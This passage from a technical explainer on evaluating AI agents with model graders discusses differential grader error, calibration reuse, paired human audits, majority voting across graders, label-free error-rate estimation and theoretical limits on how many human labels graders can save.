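Human labels don't prevent such a reversal if they measure something other than task completion. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of simulated customer conversations, found that human satisfaction was unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. A developer could therefore validate a grader carefully against customer satisfaction and still use it to choose the agent that completes fewer tasks.

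### Checking whether the error rates match

Before reusing a calibration, a developer can label some runs from each agent and compare the grader's J on them. Fiedler recommends this check, and his own data show both its value and its limits. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions, with Mistral Large as the grader:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.40 |
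| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 95% interval for the difference in J | −0.46 to −0.13 | −0.25 to +0.02 |
| True difference, Gemma minus Qwen | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Difference in pass rates | −12.7 points | −4.6 points |
| Difference after a shared correction | −33.0 points | −8.9 points |

On biology, the check would have shown the developer that the grader was clearly worse at judging Gemma's answers. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so the wrong result looked conclusive. Calibrating the grader separately on each model removed that false certainty but widened the interval to between −64 and +53 points.

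On mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so the check gave no clear warning. The shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, even though the two models were practically equal. Fiedler concludes that an interval containing zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

One reason is that such intervals are wide. Another is that J combines the two error rates. If a falls by 10 points and b rises by 10, J stays the same, but the grader has become more lenient towards the new agent, and δ is 10 points whatever the success rate. Comparing a and b separately is therefore better.

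### Longer runs

A grader doesn't need to know which agent it is judging for its errors to be differential. Ameur and colleagues show that it is enough for the errors to depend on features of the run, such as its length or the number of tool calls, when agents produce different kinds of run. If a developer corrects an agent's pass rate with error rates from a calibration set (a_cal and b_cal), the corrected success rate is wrong by

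B = [θ(a_cal − a) + (1 − θ)(b − b_cal)] / J_cal

where a and b are the grader's actual error rates on that agent. This is δ/J with the calibration set in place of the old version. Two agents end up in the wrong order when the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's by more than the true gap between them.

Length may matter a great deal. In the analysis of web-browsing runs described in the section on corrections, the GPT-4o grader failed about 12% of the successful runs in the shortest group and 64% of those in the longest. Suppose an agent's successes are 75% short runs and 25% long ones. The grader then fails 25% of them. An update lets the agent finish more long tasks, so its successes are now half short and half long, and the grader fails 38%. Assume that b is 10% for both versions and that the true success rate rises from 70% to 80%:

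| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 80% |
| Pass rate | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| Corrected with old error rates | 70% | 64% |

The update looks like a failure because the agent got better at the tasks that this grader judges least accurately. In the coding results, grader error had the opposite effect because the graders were more lenient with stronger agents. Developers therefore can't assume that differential error always favours the newer version.

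Ameur and colleagues didn't repeat the earlier analysis, and they make no causal claim about length. The same analysis calibrated each grader on all but one of the agents and applied the result to the agent left out. Errors in the corrected success rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

To isolate the problem, Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents with different kinds of run and gave the correction the exact error rates from the calibration runs. The corrected success rates were still off by 16.8 points on average and by 24.5 points for the worst-affected agent. In 250 repetitions, the correction never ranked the four agents correctly. When it instead used the exact error rates for each kind of run, the average error fell to 1.8 points. Random audits of the agents' own runs, combined with AIPW, had an average error of 2.1 to 2.3 points and did not require any known error rates.

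Errors in this simulation depend on the kind of run by design, so the simulation shows how badly a reused calibration can fail but not how often it does.

### Auditing both versions

The most direct remedy is a paired audit. The developer draws a random sample of tasks, obtains reference labels for both versions' runs on each task, and averages the differences between versions. The labels come from the runs under comparison, so differential grader error can't bias the result.

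PPI++ can use the grader's verdicts on the unaudited tasks to make the estimate more precise, but the gain is small. For the coding agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, an audit of 80 tasks gave a 95% interval 14.9 points wide from the test results alone. Adding a grader's verdicts narrowed it to 14.2 points, a reduction of 5%. The reduction on the web-browsing runs was 13%.

Graders help less with comparing two versions of an agent than with estimating one version's success rate, because the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ help show which version is better, and graders seem to be worse at judging those. On the web-browsing runs, J was 0.55 on tasks where two agents' results differed and 0.67 where they agreed.

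Comparing versions that perform similarly therefore requires many labels. If two versions differ on 25% of tasks and one is 5 points better overall, an audit needs about 778 labeled tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a grader as informative as those for the web-browsing runs, it needs about 613. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so even labeling every task perfectly would often fail to detect such a difference.

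For coding agents, a developer can usually run the tests on every patch, so they don't need a grader for this purpose. A paired audit is most useful when people have to produce the reference labels, but the sample is then likely to be small. An audit that small can rule out a large decline, but it can't show which of two similar versions is better.

### When an old calibration can be reused

Reuse is easiest to justify when the agent hasn't changed. If the same version attempts more tasks of the same kind, and the grader, its prompt and its inputs are also the same, there is little reason for a and b to change. Anchors can confirm that the hosted model behind the grader is stable.

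For a new version, the developer also needs evidence that a and b are almost the same as before, and precise evidence requires many labels. In the running example, a 1.6-point change in a shifts the corrected success rate by 2 points. Estimating a to within ±1.6 points takes about 1,350 labelled successes, which means labelling about 1,500 random runs. With those labels, the developer could estimate the new version's success rate to within ±1.5 points without using the grader.

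So checking the old error rates this carefully makes sense only if the result will be used in several later evaluations. Fiedler suggests sharing a calibration across evaluations once it has proved stable for a particular grader and set of models. But in the coding results, the graders' errors changed with the agents' ability, so the calibration may not hold for a release that improves the agent, which is the kind developers most want to measure.

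More grader verdicts can't replace the missing human labels. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops a way to rank new models from old human comparisons and new grader verdicts. It shows that no number of grader verdicts can remove the uncertainty in the scale set by the old human comparisons.

A developer without new labels can still use the old calibration to calculate a range for the corrected success rate. δ is a weighted average of the changes in the two error rates, so it can't be larger than the larger change. If neither rate has moved by more than 3 points, the running example's corrected success rate is off by at most 3/0.7 = 4.3 points, before allowing for sampling error. That error could explain an apparent improvement of 2 points, but not one of 10. The 3-point limit needs justification, such as earlier audits of similar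 updates, and the coding agents show that much larger changes are possible.

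## Can more graders or stronger graders replace human labels?

Grader verdicts cost less than human labels, so a developer may try to make up for missing labels by asking the same grader several times, combining different graders, or paying for a more capable one.

### Asking the same grader again

A language model may return different verdicts on the same run, and a majority vote over several readings removes some of that randomness. Whether it also removes errors depends on which runs the grader gets wrong. Both graders below fail 10% of good runs on a single reading:

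| Errors on good runs | One reading | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a third of them with 30% probability, never the rest | 10% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Fails a sixth of them with 60% probability, never the rest | 10% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

The grader in the top row usually judges each run correctly, so voting helps. The other grader is usually wrong about the runs it finds difficult, so voting makes its errors on those runs nearly certain. Ameur and colleagues state that taking the majority of three or more independent readings moves the grader's accuracy on each kind of run further from 50%, whether it started above or below. A developer can see that the readings of a run split 60 to 40, but can't tell from the split which side is right.

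Some graders also have little randomness to remove. In Im's customer-service study, GPT-4.1 mini nearly always repeated its verdicts but passed most of the bad runs.

Using the extra calls to grade parts of a run separately doesn't reliably improve grading either. In *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of iPhone agents, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) graded each screenshot separately instead of the whole run. The grader became more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad.

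### Majority votes among different graders

Now take three different graders, each with a false-fail rate of 10%. The majority wrongly fails a good run when at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three graders make the same mistakes, the majority fails 10% of good runs, as a single grader would. If half of each grader's mistakes are common to all three, the majority fails 5.8% of good runs, and adding more graders of this kind would not bring that below 5%.

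Majority voting also helps only if each grader is right more than half the time on the runs in question. If three independent graders each pass 75% of bad runs, their majority vote will pass 84% of them.

Error rates that high occur in practice. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 language models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty high-school-level Python programs. Overall, the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

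The study then used the verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6 to 14.8 percentage points. Treating feedback as invalid whenever at least 4 of the 14 models judged it invalid reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. This veto was also less affected by the 9.7% of verdicts that were malformed or missing.

The voting threshold can greatly change how much invalid feedback graders catch. In a simplified case where 14 graders each catch 25% of invalid feedback and err independently, a majority vote would flag about 1% of it and a four-vote veto about 48%. Real graders' errors aren't independent, so this calculation can't determine the best threshold. That threshold depends on the graders, the task and how common invalid outputs are, and a developer needs labels to check it.

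The study's most accurate method used regression to estimate each grader's two error rates from five sets of human-labelled feedback. It reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, and annotating the feedback took about 200 person-hours.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Under a strong assumption, three graders are enough to estimate all of their error rates without any labels. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979 for human observers. Statisticians call it a latent-class model because nobody observes each case's true category.

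The assumption is that the graders err independently given the truth, as in the earlier method for recovering a grader's error rates from imperfect human labels. The graders then agree more often than chance only because their verdicts all depend on the truth.

Suppose three graders all have the error rates from the running example, and the agent succeeds on 90% of runs. Each grader passes 83% of runs, so by chance two of them would both pass 68.9%. In fact they both pass 73.3%. The difference, 4.4 points, is the covariance of their verdicts, and for graders j and k it equals

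c_jk = θ(1 − θ) J_j J_k

A similar quantity measures the three-way pattern. Score each pass as 1 and each mismatch as 0, subtract the grader's own pass rate, multiply the three results for each run, and average over runs. This gives

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J₁J₂J₃

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

In the example, the left side is 7.11, which fits a success rate θ of either 10% or 90%. T is negative, so θ is above 50% and must be 90%. The covariance then gives J = 0.7, and the pass rate gives b = 0.83 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 20%, which leaves a = 10%.

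The method works because the verdicts give seven numbers (three pass rates, three covariances and T) for seven unknowns (θ and two error rates per grader). Two graders give only three numbers for five unknowns. The graders must also be better than chance. Without this condition, the same verdicts could come from an agent that succeeds on 10% of runs and three graders that are wrong on most runs.

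### When the graders make the same mistakes

With the same three graders, if half of each one's mistakes are common to all three, the method estimates a false-fail rate of 5% instead of 10%, a false-pass rate of 7% instead of 20%, and a success rate of 87% instead of 90%. If the graders share all their mistakes, they always agree, so the method estimates that both error rates are zero and that the agent succeeds on 83% of runs.

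The output doesn't show this, because with three graders there are seven unknowns and only seven numbers to fit, so the fit can be exact. Using four graders would give some extra numbers to check the fit against, but if the graders all make exactly the same mistakes, the fit is perfect however many graders there are.

In practice, graders often seem to make the same mistakes. The analysis of Lù and colleagues' web-browsing runs that Ameur and colleagues cite also compared the three graders' verdicts with one another. Among runs with the same expert label and similar length, it found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between their verdicts, where 0 means independence. Two of the three graders used the same underlying model.

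Ameur and colleagues also simulated three graders and increased the dependence between them. The average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the error of an audit that labelled a random 10% of runs stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. Dependence reached only 0.23 in the simulation. If that figure is on the same scale as the web-browsing results, the label-free method could do considerably worse on real graders.

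The label-free method was nearly as accurate as the audit when the graders' errors were least dependent on each other, and it takes no human time. But a developer needs labelled runs to find out whether the errors are independent. The developer can instead assume a limit on the dependence and report a range. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, the true success rate was 52.5%, the estimate assuming independence was 50.2%, and the range was 41% to 60%. The limit has to come from something other than the three graders' verdicts, such as human calibration. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend using a panel only as a sensitivity analysis alongside an audit.

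### Unanimity on borderline cases

A developer might trust a panel at least when every model agrees. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested this on a step that comes before grading, which is deciding whether code can check a condition in a rule or whether the condition needs judgement. For example, code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) sorted individual conditions into these two groups.

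The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but the kappas were only 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance. GPT-4o labeled 41 of those conditions checkable, and Llama labeled 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models seem to have ranked the conditions similarly but used different cutoffs, much like the graders in the web-browsing studies.

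Simple rewording changed Claude Opus's answer on 33% of borderline conditions and GPT-4o's on 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on control cases. This is a better sign of unreliability than the confidence Rhodes attributes to the contradictory answers, because the prompt didn't allow the models to hedge.

On 73 rules for a credit agent that a company had deployed, the models tended to make the same error, calling conditions checkable when they needed judgement. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on regulations, did so most often. All four models agreed that 41 of the conditions were checkable, but 7 of those (17%) were not. One rule forbids the agent to set a field called customer_consent_logged without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so reading it would only show what the agent had claimed, even though the field's name makes the check look like a simple lookup.

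More detailed instructions increased agreement on the regulations without making the answers reliable. They turned 71 disputed conditions into unanimous ones, but the new consensus was right on 57.7% of them, whereas always answering "checkable" would have been right on 74.6%. These accuracy figures are uncertain because a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulations. The agreement figures don't depend on those labels, and agreement was similarly low on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted.

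### Separating the grader's effect from the agent's

When people and models have both graded several agents, a regression can estimate how much of a score comes from the grader and how much from the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's framework, by Dubois and colleagues, does this. For pass/fail verdicts on two versions of an agent, it amounts to

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × agent + β₃ × grader × agent

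Here "grader" is +1 for the model and −1 for a person, and "agent" is +1 for the new version and −1 for the old one. A positive β₁ means the model is more lenient than people overall. A positive β₂ means the new version scores better, averaged over both kinds of grader. A positive β₃, the interaction, means the model favours the new version more than people do.

The two versions in the previous section had true success rates of 58% and 60%, but the grader's pass rates were 59% and 64%. If people judge correctly, the new version's odds of passing are 1.09 times the old version's according to people and 1.24 times according to the grader. The interaction measures how much larger the grader's ratio is, which here is 1.24 / 1.09, or 1.14 times.

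β₃ isn't quite the same as differential error. With the running example's grader, an agent that improves from 80% to 90% raises its true odds of success by a factor of 2.25 but its odds of passing by only 1.54. The interaction is negative even though a and b haven't changed, because an imperfect grader shrinks differences. A developer who finds an interaction still has to estimate a and b separately for each version to learn its cause.

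The framework is Bayesian, so it estimates a range of plausible values for each effect. It can include effects for individual graders, particular tasks and response length. A grader-by-task effect helps distinguish random disagreement from a grader consistently treating some tasks differently. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, so their examples illustrate the method but aren't evidence of how real graders behave.

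They also suggest treating a grader and a person as equivalent if β₁ is very likely between −0.18 and 0.18. That is a loose standard for measuring success rates, since it allows the two pass rates to differ by up to 9 percentage points when they are near 50%.

The regression organises human labels but doesn't replace them. Without those labels, it can show that one model grades more strictly than another, but not which is closer to human judgement.

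### Graders that open the files

A stronger grader can be a better model or the same model with better evidence. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of better evidence across 24 investment-banking tasks. The agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and reports, and each task had a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria. Two bankers judged all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

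The team built a grader called Gandalf, which is itself an agent. It works in a copy of the environment where the graded agent worked, opens the files in their original formats, runs code on them, and decides for itself what to inspect. It can't change the original files. The study compared it with graders that see less. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model in each, these are the shares of criteria they judged wrongly:

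| Criterion | Gandalf (opens the files) | Archipelago (reads text extracted from them) | AutoRubric (reads only the record of actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matches the source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Required sections and files are present | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Accounting conventions are followed | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Values agree across sheets and files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
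| Visual presentation | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
| All banking criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

Opening the files helped most with calculations and accounting. It didn't help with tracing values across files, which was difficult for every grader. The overall advantage of opening them was small on these tasks.

Gandalf's advantage over Archipelago was much larger in a second set of 396 criteria, where agents sent messages and managed calendars. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% and Archipelago on 21.8%, probably because extracted text is poor evidence of what the agent's tools did. AutoRubric, which reads the tool calls, was wrong on 7.6%. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of opening files. When Dücker and colleagues removed some of Gandalf's specialised data tools on the banking tasks, they found no clear change in accuracy, perhaps because the graded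 agents had already saved much of the same data in their files.

Changing the model inside Gandalf had a surprisingly large effect on the direction of its errors. The published counts give these rates for the banking criteria:

| Model in Gandalf | a | b | J | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 14% | 0.79 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 4% | 0.86 | 61% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16% | 3% | 0.81 | 56% |

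The bankers judged that the agents had met 66% of the criteria. Gemini 3 Flash got this average right because its two kinds of error happened to cancel. Switching to GPT-6.1-Sol would lower the agents' score by 10 points for the same files. A developer without the bankers' labels would have three different scores and no way to choose between them.

Even a small error rate per criterion adds up. The median number of criteria was 104, and if a run met all of them, Gemini 3 Flash would still wrongly mark about seven as unmet on average. The study had only one run per task, from two models, so the error rates may differ for other agents.

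### How many labels can a grader save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader can agree with the truth on 90% of an agent's runs and still give a pass rate that is wrong by 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, such a grader can therefore be trusted to rank two agents only if their pass rates differ by more than 20 points.

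A grader can rank agents that are better than itself in reverse order. Suppose developers test stronger models on yes-or-no questions and use the grader's own answers as the key. If the stronger models are right wherever the grader is right, they differ in accuracy only on questions the grader gets wrong. Correct answers to those questions are scored as errors, so the best model gets the lowest score.

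Methods such as PPI++ can correct such errors using a random sample of human labels. In the running example, using the grader with PPI++ would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 31%.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that if the grader is no more accurate than the agent it judges, no method can save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts the grader supplies. 200 labels with the grader's help are then worth at most 400 without it. For agent runs, this limit applies when the share of runs the grader classifies correctly is no higher than the share on which the agent succeeds.

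The grader in the running example meets this condition, since it is right on 89% of runs and the agent succeeds on 90%. A grader is less accurate than the agent exactly when more than half of its mismatch verdicts are wrong, so these are the graders the theorem applies to.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are pass or fail. For graders that return a score on a continuous scale, Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version.
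- The estimate is unbiased. Methods that accept some bias in exchange for less variance, such as Shen and colleagues' bounded error rates, fall outside it.
- The labelled runs are a simple random sample. Auditing some runs more often than others can do better.

The last assumption leaves the most room for improvement. In the running example, auditing mismatches more often than passes would raise the saving from 31% to about 50%. A grader that passed almost no failed runs could save far more, because the developer could use nearly all the labels on its mismatches. The developer would still need to label some passes to know that the grader passed so few failed runs.

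Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. Model graders rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The benefit was smaller still in the previous section's comparison of two versions of an agent, where the interval narrowed by 5% to 13%.

The limit doesn't apply to a grader that is more accurate than the agent. A grader that misjudges 2% of good runs and 2% of bad runs can save about 81% of the labels for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the same grader is less accurate than the agent, and the saving falls to 32%.

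A grader doesn't have to be more capable than the agent to judge its work well, because checking work can be easier than doing it, especially with access to the files. On the banking tasks, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash judged about 91% of criteria correctly, while the agents met only 66%. If we treat criteria from the same run as independent, the grader's error rates imply that it would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 63%. But if a better agent met 95% of the criteria and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the reduction would be about 31%.
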